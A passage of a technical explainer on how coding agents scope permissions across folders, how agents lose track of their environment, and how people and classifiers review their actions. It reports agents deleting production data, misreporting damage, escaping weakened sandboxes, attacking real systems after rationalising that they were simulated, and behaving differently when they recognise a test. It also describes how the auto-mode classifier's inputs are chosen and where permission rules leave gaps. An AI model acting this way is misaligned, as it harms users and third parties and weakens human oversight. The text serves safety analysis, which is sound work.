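- `shop` allows edits in `src` and denies reading its `.env` file.
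- `infra` denies reading its `.env` file and denies edits in `production`, the folder of scripts for the live servers.

In Claude Code, each team stores these rules in its own repository's shared settings, with paths that start from the project. The developer has trusted both projects and uses Manual mode. In Codex, the developer writes one profile with both folders as roots. The profile makes the roots writable, denies access to `.env` files and makes any `production` folder at the top of a root read-only. The table shows the result for four files, assuming no other rules apply.

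| File | Claude Code started in `shop`, with `infra` added | Claude Code started in `infra`, with `shop` added | Codex with one profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop/src/prices.py` | Read and edit | Read, ask before editing | Read and edit |
| `shop/.env` | Blocked | Read, ask before editing | Blocked |
| `infra/.env` | Read, ask before editing | Blocked | Blocked |
| `infra/production/servers.conf` | Read, ask before editing | Read only | Read only |

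When the developer starts Claude Code in `shop`, neither of `infra`'s protections has any effect. The agent can read `infra/.env` without a prompt. It must still ask before editing the live servers' scripts, but only in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, the mode that accepts edits automatically also covers added folders, so in that mode the agent could change `servers.conf` without asking. Both of `infra`'s rules work whenever someone starts a session there, so its owners have little reason to suspect that the rules fail elsewhere.

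The developer can close this gap by rewriting the rules in their personal settings, with paths that start from the home folder. Copying the rules unchanged into `shop`'s settings would not work, because their paths would then start from `shop`. Personal settings protect only the developer's own sessions, so a colleague who adds `infra` to a session has to write the same rules.

The Codex profile applies the same rules wherever the session starts, but it has other drawbacks. It makes most of `infra` writable in every session that uses the profile, including one meant only to fix a rounding error in `shop`. The rule about `production` also applies in `shop`, where a folder of that name might hold harmless product photos. The protection also depends on the developer's profile rather than on settings in `infra`. Codex looks for a project's settings by searching upward from the working directory,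 so it would probably miss any that `infra`'s owners kept there.

A profile can also miss files it is meant to block. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to list the files that match a pattern such as "every `.env` file at any depth" before the sandbox starts. A setting limits how many folders deep it looks, so with a limit of three, a `.env` file further down may stay readable.

Codex and Claude Code also treat exceptions differently. In a Codex profile, a more specific path overrides a broader one, so a developer can deny `infra` but allow `infra/docs`. An allow rule in Claude Code cannot make such an exception to a deny rule. Codex's approach makes narrow access easier to grant, but anyone reading a deny rule has to check the rest of the profile for exceptions.

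### How long an approval lasts and how far it reaches

Developers also create rules by answering prompts. The next table compares Claude Code with Amazon's coding agent Kiro and Cognition's terminal agent Devin CLI. It is based on Kiro's permissions page of 18 November 2026 and Devin's undated permissions page.

| What one answer can cover | Claude Code | Kiro | Devin CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
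| The rest of the session | File edits | Yes | Yes |
| One project, for this user | Shell commands | Yes | Yes |
| One project, for the whole team | Only in its Visual Studio Code extension | No | Yes |
| Every project on the computer | Not from a terminal prompt | Yes | Yes |

An approval that lasts longer or covers more prevents more prompts, but the developer grants it while looking at one action. In Devin CLI, one option saves the approval to the project's shared configuration file, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions can change the rules for colleagues who never saw the prompt.

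Approving file edits can also expand where shell commands can write. When Devin CLI runs with its sandbox on, the file-editing tools still require approval because they work outside the sandbox. If the user responds by granting write access to a folder, Devin CLI expands the sandbox so that later shell commands can write there too. A developer who meant to approve careful edits in `infra` has then also allowed any script the agent runs to write there.

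A permission meant for one agent session can reach others if it is stored in settings they share. A user reported this problem in Cursor, a code editor with an agent that also runs in a terminal. In *Agent Session Scoped Permissions*, a request on Cursor's forum, the user describes running several agents at once and wanting to supervise only some of them. The user's own hook could approve edits inside an agent's workspace, but Cursor still asked about edits outside it. The only way the user found to stop those prompts was to list the outside folder in a settings file shared by every agent session, which gave them all the permission. The user asked for grants that apply to a single session. This is one person's account, and Cursor may have changed since. Claude Code's command for adding a folder avoids the problem by applying only to the current session.

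A permission prompt can make a rule seem narrower than it is. When a Kiro user has several folders open in one window, the option to save a rule for a workspace names a particular folder. According to Kiro's documentation, the label does not change enforcement, and rules about shell commands apply to the whole session. A developer with `shop` and `infra` open could allow a deployment command "for `shop`" and unknowingly let the agent run it in `infra` without asking.

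### Parallel worktrees

Worktrees separate agents' files but not all their approvals. Suppose the agent in `shop-checkout` asks to run a script that resets the store's test data, and the developer approves it and chooses not to be asked again. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves this approval with the main copy of the repository. The agent in `shop` can then run the script without asking, and the approval remains after the developer deletes `shop-checkout`. On Windows, the approval normally stays with the worktree.

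Sharing approvals between worktrees spares the developer from answering the same question in each one, and it makes sense if the two folders hold nearly the same code. But worktrees exist so that their contents can differ, and the approved script may do something different on another branch.

Claude Code tries to keep an agent in a worktree from changing the main copy. It blocks its file tools from editing the main copy, and it blocks shell commands that run in the main copy or point Git at it. It does not track which files a shell command writes, so only the ordinary permission rules and the sandbox can stop a command that copies a file into the main copy.

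### Several projects in one repository

Some companies keep many projects in one repository, called a monorepo. If `shop` and `infra` were folders in a monorepo, a session started at the top could access both, while one started in `shop` could access only `shop` until the developer granted more. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code in a monorepo or large codebase* recommends starting at the top for tasks that span projects and in a subfolder for tasks within a single project.

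The starting folder also determines which rules apply. Claude Code reads shared settings only from the folder where the session starts, but it loads written instructions from the folders above as well. If the company puts a deny rule and a matching instruction at the top of the monorepo, an agent started in `shop` receives only the instruction. The team might see the agent obey the instruction and conclude that the rule works.

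Anthropic therefore tells teams to make each project's settings complete on their own. Worktrees also require a second copy of the deny rules at the top of the repository, because when Claude Code creates a worktree from a session in `shop`, the new session starts at the top of the worktree and reads the settings there. A team with many projects has to keep many copies consistent. Anthropic's guide includes no check for copies that have come to differ, as Roy's two lists of denied commands did.

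Developers don't need to copy the shell command rules in their personal settings for a repository this way, because Claude Code normally reads those settings no matter where in the repository the session starts.

### Instruction files guide the model

AGENTS.md is a text file in which a project's owners write instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Several products read it, and Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. A repository can contain many of these files, each with advice about its own folder.

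Products combine nested instruction files in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads at most one file per folder and joins them in order from the top of the project down. Instructions from a folder closer to the agent's work override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. Codex stops adding files when the total reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, so a long general file at the top can use up the space before Codex reaches the closest instructions.

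Claude Code also joins the instruction files from the top down, but Anthropic does not promise that the nearest one takes precedence. If two instructions conflict, Claude may choose one arbitrarily. Instruction files in subfolders load only when the agent opens a file there, and those in added folders don't load by default. The developer's agent may therefore edit `infra` without reading the instruction in `infra`'s AGENTS.md to leave `production` alone.

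A personal file can even stop an agent from reading a shared one. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly, but by default it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above. A developer's private notes file, CLAUDE.local.md, also counts for this check, so adding one with a few personal preferences stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md unless the developer changes a setting. *Agentic Coding*, from the contributor guide for OpenStack's Nova cloud software, tells contributors not to assume that other people's tools read the same local files or apply the same order of precedence.

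When Claude Code gives a subagent its own worktree, the subagent starts with the instructions from the main conversation. If the worktree is in the default location, the subagent does not load the CLAUDE.md at the top of it, even if that branch has a different version of the file.

These files are still useful because they can include guidance that no permission rule can express, such as which server script to change first. But they don't enforce anything, so Anthropic tells users to use a hook if they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

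### Combining rules from several folders

Harnesses already combine rules from several levels. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks an organisation's settings highest, followed by command-line options, a user's settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the user's settings for all projects. If a setting can have only one value, the value from the highest level usually applies. Lists of permission rules are merged across levels, so a denial at any level holds. Kiro applies the strictest permission rule, whatever its level.

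None of this helps with a folder whose rules the harness never loads. Let D with a label stand for the actions that one source of rules denies. For a session started in `shop`, Claude Code blocks

D(organisation) ∪ D(user) ∪ D(`shop`).

Adding `infra` to the session gives the agent more files but leaves this set unchanged, because D(`infra`) is not in it.

When only the launch folder's rules apply, a developer can find all the project's rules in one place, and an added repository can't grant itself permissions. But the same file can be blocked in one session and readable in another, depending on where the agent was launched, and the people who know which files in `infra` are dangerous can't restrict access to them when work starts elsewhere.

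A harness could instead apply the rules of the folder nearest to each file. `infra`'s protections would then apply to its files in any session. This works for a file tool, which acts on one file at a time, but a shell command may read from `shop` and write to `infra`, so it has no single nearest folder. Nearest-folder rules would also be dangerous if they could loosen limits. A library the developer copied into `shop` could include a settings file that allowed everything in the library's folder, including changes to scripts the developer would later run.

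Organisation-wide rules avoid both problems because they apply wherever a session starts and no project can override them. An administrator can use them to forbid reading `.env` files everywhere, but probably doesn't know each repository well enough to realise that `production` means live servers in `infra` and photographs in `shop`. Rules with full paths also fail if developers keep their copies of a repository in different places. A settings file that an administrator installs on a laptop does not reach a cloud session, although settings delivered from Anthropic's servers do. A developer working alone may have no administrator to set these rules.

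The remaining option is to collect the denials from every folder the agent can reach and resolve each path relative to the folder whose owners wrote the rule. In the example, this would add D(`infra`) to the set above and protect both of `infra`'s files without making anything else writable. Accepting denials from an unvetted folder is also fairly safe, and Claude Code already does this before a user trusts a project.

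Collecting denials would block some legitimate work. Anthropic suggests using deny rules to keep generated files out of the model's context, and such a rule in `infra` could hide a file that the task in `shop` needs. A rule about a shell command has no path to resolve, so `infra`'s ban on a deployment command would also block that command in `shop`. A hostile repository's rules could deny so much that the agent could do nothing, though the developer could then remove the folder.

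For file rules, these drawbacks seem less serious than silently dropping a protection. A developer can see and deal with an unnecessary refusal, but nobody sees that `infra/.env` has become readable. A sensible design would take allow rules only from the user, the organisation and the trusted launch folder, but take path denials from every folder in the session. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a product that works this way. Until one does, a rule in the `infra` repository can't protect a file from sessions that start elsewhere. The repository's owners have to ask an administrator to add the rule for everyone, or keep the secret out of the folder.

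## How do agents come to act in the wrong directory or environment?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do damage if it is wrong about where it is. A developer who is unsure can check the window's title or open the folder, but the model has to work out its location using only the text of its conversation, such as the folder that the harness reported at the start, the commands it has issued since then and their output. Here, an agent "believes" it is in `shop` if its commands make sense only there.

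### How an agent loses track

Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole session, so a move to another folder lasts until the next move. Others start a new shell for each call, so every command starts in the session's folder. Either design works if the model assumes the right one. Suppose an agent whose session folder is `shop` moves to `infra` in one call, then deletes a folder it names only as `build` in the next. The command targets `infra/build` if the shell stayed open, but `shop/build` if the harness started a new one.

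| What the agent assumes | One shell stays open | A new shell for each call |
|---|---|---|
| The move lasted | Deletes `infra/build`, as intended | Deletes `shop/build` by mistake |
| The move ended with the first call | Deletes `infra/build` by mistake | Deletes `shop/build`, as intended |

If both projects have a `build` folder, neither mistake produces an error. The conversation may not make clear which directory is current either. In Codex, for example, it contains both the old location and the new one, so the model has to use the later one.

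A failed move has the same effect as a forgotten one. If the agent misspells `infra`, the shell reports an error and stays in `shop`. Shells normally continue to the next command after an error, so a deletion meant for `infra` happens in `shop` unless the agent made the deletion depend on the move succeeding. The error may be one line in a long output, and some programs print nothing useful when they fail.

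Long sessions can also cause mistakes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary might record that the agent changed a database's settings but omit that it was the test database.

In a September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic measured how summaries affected one model's account of its surroundings. Its researchers paused the record of a 1,881-action run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The actions did affect real systems throughout most of the run. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% early on, dropped to about 15% by action 250, and then varied between about 5% and 25% until the first summary, at about action 870. It then fell to nearly zero. After the second summary, at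 about action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. Whether the systems were real did not change at either summary.

Names can mislead an agent even when it remembers everything. Programs often find their database through a variable such as `DATABASE_URL`, which has the same name in test and production. Only the value differs, and it may be an address that doesn't show whether customers depend on the machine it points to.

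An agent can also mistake one target for another with a similar name. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one whose name seemed closest and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

### A folder that was never created

Anuraag Gupta lost his files in July 2025 because an agent did not notice that a step had failed. Gupta, whom Slashdot identifies as a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, had asked Google's Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder.

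The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.

The moves then overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to reverse the moves failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. A missing destination folder would explain this. A move command normally puts each file inside the destination folder, but if the folder doesn't exist, the command may treat the destination as a new name for the file, so each file takes the same name and replaces the one before.

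The agent needed no special authority, because anyone who can move their own files can also overwrite them. A path rule would probably not have helped, since Gupta wanted the agent to change these files. The missing safeguard was a check that the folder existed before the first move, or a move command that does not overwrite existing files.

Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop. A commenter quoted the agent's explanation in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion that Gupta started under the username anuraag2601. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that its moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". By its account, the security constraints that stopped it from searching outside the project folder had not prevented the loss.

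This incident is better documented than most. The AI Incident Database links to Gupta's GitHub report and to what he presents as the full session record, so others can check the order of events.

### A development agent that could reach production

In the same month, an agent made by Replit, whose service builds software from users' descriptions, deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote that it did so during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, writing that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025).

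The agent's beliefs are less clear here than in Gupta's case. Masad's words suggest that it was doing development work and that its commands reached live data because Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin saw the deletion as disobedience, and in posts that The Stack reproduced, he asked how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Both accounts may be accurate, since an agent can break an instruction to leave things alone and also misjudge which database its next command will change.

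Either way, the agent could do the damage only because it had access to production, and Replit's main repair removed that access. Masad said that the company had begun to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", according to LatestLY. Replit also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and worked on a mode that lets users plan changes with the agent without risking live code. Separation is a stronger protection than the planning mode because it works whether the agent is confused or disobedient, while the planning mode protects only users who remember to choose it.

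The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring one was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. Gemini CLI had made the opposite mistake, describing overwritten files as merely misplaced. After an accident, an agent's description of the damage is a guess based on the same text that misled it, so the owner should check the system directly before giving up on the data or doing anything else to it.

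Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. In March 2026, *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) relayed a report that the agent had deleted two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots, which are stored copies used to restore a database. Whatever led the agent to delete the setup, the permissions it was using covered both the live data and the copies.

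### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by agents includes the search for access tokens mentioned earlier, and Anthropic lists three more cases. One agent deleted branches from a shared Git server after misinterpreting an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations on a production database. A migration changes a database's structure and sometimes its data, so running one at the wrong time can break every program that uses the database.

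Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, but a mistake about location can be part of an overeager action. In a case adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Git can hold branches on the developer's computer and on a shared server, often under the same names. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user had not specified a location and may have meant only the local copies, but the agent chose the server, where a mistake would affect other people.

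Anthropic does not say whether the agent in the migration case mistook the production database for a test copy or knew it was production and went ahead. The fix depends on which happened. A clearer label on the database could prevent a mix-up, but an agent that knows it is working on production needs a firmer limit, such as credentials that work only for the test system. Anthropic responded to these cases with the classifier in auto mode.

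### Real systems that models treated as a simulation

When an agent's task is to attack something, a mistake about the environment can turn a permitted exercise into a real break-in. AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises that reached real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises.

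| Model | What it took for granted | What was true | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the fictional target's name was part of the exercise | The company had no connection with the exercise | The model recognised that the company was real, but no run stopped for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry to which it uploaded a malicious software package was simulated | The package ran on 15 real systems | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
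| An internal research model | The systems it found online were part of the exercise | It had broken into an unrelated company's application | The model realised that its target was real and stopped |

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The models needed little authority to do this. The open connection let them reach the systems, and they got into some through weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. The safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models were off, as is standard in tests of what a model can do.

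Opus 4.7 assumed that the company was a legitimate target because it had the right name and the exercise network could reach it. This reasoning resembles ambient authority because it treats being able to reach a system as permission to attack it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It has since increased its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It thinks that isolating the machines as planned would have prevented the incidents, and that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

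### Why Anthropic no longer calls it a simple mistake

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It said the models had acted, "arguably reasonably", on false information they had received about their environment. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

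The new assessment identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found that both were worst in Mythos 5.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was not real. It did not recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. When security companies' scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

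To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described incoming evidence that way only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the model did address the question for most of its actions, and in 72% of them it described the output as part of the simulation.

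An innocent mistake should also become less common as evidence against it accumulates. Anthropic edited the text before the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, making the systems look more clearly real, and reran the model from there. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

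Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When Anthropic added a line saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

The model's answers to direct questions also depended on more than the evidence. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the test's operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%.

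These results do not establish that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and found only weak signs that its internal state didn't match its words. Other language models graded most of the answers, so exact percentages are less reliable than differences between conditions. The charge of recklessness depends less on these uncertainties. A model that thinks there is even a modest chance it is attacking real people's systems should stop and find out, and Mythos 5 never systematically checked whether the systems were real once it was online.

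The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, then later corrected itself and stopped. But it kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic also tested inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It varied how many turns Mythos 5 completed between reading the reminder and reaching a harmful action.

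| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model apparently gave more weight to its recent activity than to an instruction it had read a few turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Developers usually state their limits once, at the start of a session or in an instruction file, so a similar effect in ordinary coding would be a serious problem. The figures may not apply there, because in these reruns the model was already well into an attack when it read the reminder. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to attack anything.

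A model can go too far even when it hasn't been given false information about its internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

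### How often do models reach outside a weakened sandbox?

More capable models may make fewer mistakes about where they are and still not stay within their limits more reliably. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation, while more capable ones are better at finding paths that nobody thought to block. It had seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Later, an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

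Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure such behaviour (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The task description can add pressure, for example by calling the work urgent, but it never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each flawed one, so the model cannot affect real systems. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

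Siren separates three things that a single "escape rate" would combine: whether the model reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable justification. On the second measure, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

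杨 reports that in Siren, the newer Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 still reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unjustified use of what was there in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

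An agent can create a risk for a developer by reading credentials, even if it never uses them. If the agent in `shop` opens the production credentials and then decides not to use them, the database is safe. But the credentials are now in the conversation, and a later summary may include them without the agent's reason for not using them.

Missing information seems to explain some attempts to reach outside the sandbox, so a high rate of attempts doesn't show how many were deliberate. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), attempts fell by 68% to 96%. The newest models then made an attempt in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. The same text also told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, so the improvement may come from that instruction as much as from the description. Either way, a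 developer can easily tell an agent where it is and what to do when it can't access something.

Test results may also look better than real behaviour if a model recognises the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of the transcripts, found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

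Awareness of this kind probably doesn't explain most of the improvement on Siren. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same for awareness in the audits, but Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without justification about eight times as often as the worst of the newer models. The comparison is rough because the audits and Siren are different tests, and a model might recognise one more easily than the other.

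Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. In this case they were right, so their behaviour does not show what they would do on the real internet.

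### What incident reports cannot show about frequency

Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt agents, so its rates do not indicate how often agents leave their sandboxes in everyday work. Incident reports, which come from real use or real tests, show that a failure can happen and often how, but they omit the number of similar sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Even when a company publishes a total, the rate depends on what it counts. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of those runs, about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. The UK institute's rate was nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, partly because the institute had deliberately opened the internet and tested a single model, and partly because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real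 organisations' systems.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including those from the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other case as severe. Another large incident in those records is therefore less likely, but an automated search can miss a case whose signs it was not built to recognise.

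Victims may not notice either. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. A developer whose agent edits the wrong copy of a file may blame a colleague or never find out.

Public reports are also a selective sample. Gupta and Lemkin had lost data, or thought they had, and told the story online. Someone who restores a misplaced edit from Git in a minute has little reason to write about it. But news sites, discussion forums and incident databases repeat dramatic stories, so one event can look like several. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of the number of accidents.

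Companies that run agents can count incidents more systematically. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It says the set is small because each example requires a real attempt that somebody noticed and labelled. The set is useful for testing a safeguard, but it doesn't give an accident rate without the number of sessions it was drawn from.

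Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. At exactly 0.01%, ten sessions of 1,000 completions each would contain one such action on average. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount, and the category is not limited to mistakes about location. To estimate how often agents confuse test with production, a company would have to count the sessions in which an agent could reach both, and then count those in which it changed the wrong one.

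## Can a person or a second model catch an action outside the scope?

A command that reaches the wrong database can satisfy every permission rule, so the last chance to stop it is a review just before it runs. The developer does this review in Claude Code's Manual mode, and a second model does most of it in auto mode. Either reviewer has to judge whether an action fits the task, often from little more than the text of a command.

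### What an approval prompt leaves out

A command's effect can depend on facts that aren't in its text. In each of these cases, the prompt could look the same whether or not the action was harmless.

| Missing fact | What the developer approves | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| The current directory | Deleting `build` | The command deletes `infra/build`, because the agent has left `shop` |
| Where a link leads | A shell command that writes to `common/settings.py` | The command changes a file in `infra`, because `common` is a link |
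| The account in use | Restarting the database | The production database restarts, because the terminal is logged in to the production account |

A developer could look these facts up in another window, but few people would do so for every prompt. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's May 2026 post, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%, though most of the requests were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some dialogs, though they may reject a plan because it is incomplete rather than dangerous.

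Many developers skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts, and Anthropic's cut them by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

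### The test with 1,053 people

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

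| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six, so having a person check after auto mode would have added little. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

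This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but the testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study mainly tested whether people read the prompts. A deletion in the wrong folder can look routine even to someone who reads the prompt, so the 89% may not apply to such mistakes.

### How auto mode reviews an action

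As described earlier, permission rules run first, edits in the working directory skip the classifier, and most other actions go to it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which covers versions up to 2.1.311, a narrow allow rule lets an action through without review. With a saved approval, the store's tests therefore skip the classifier. Reads skip it too, but the first time a file tool reads outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow such reads. Changes to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, usually go to the classifier even inside the working directory. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and can look for another way to do the task.

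The classifier that Anthropic described in March 2026 works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second examines the same material with written reasoning and clears most of the false alarms.

When Claude Code runs this check itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes the tool output because planted instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

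The drawback is that evidence about location often appears only in a tool's output. If a command prints the name of the database it is connected to, the agent receives that name but the classifier doesn't. Anthropic has since restored some of this information. Claude Code now checks the repository's state before a command that could discard uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier.

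After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action. If nobody is available to answer, as can happen in an unattended run, Claude Code ended the run in the March design. According to the current documentation, the action now stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

### What the classifier trusts

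By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes, which are the copies of the repository that Git exchanges changes with. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier uses this list to decide what counts as external, and it treats anything external as a possible destination for leaked data. It cannot identify which servers and storage belong to the developer's company, so the user or an administrator has to describe them.

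A remote counts as inside the boundary only if it was there when the session started. Otherwise, the agent could add a remote and send the code to it, choosing its own boundary as the model could in the Codex flaw. Claude Code also ignores classifier settings stored in the repository, since a stranger may have written them.

Other repositories on the same computer are outside the default scope too. Willison (2026) quoted the launch rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and they treated moving from the starting repository into another as going beyond the task. Auto mode may therefore block an agent that moves from `shop` into `infra`, even if the developer has written no rule about `infra`.

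The classifier can also take account of the environment, which a path rule can't. By default, it treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. This helps only if the company names its systems clearly, so a production database called `db-7` gets no such protection until someone lists it.

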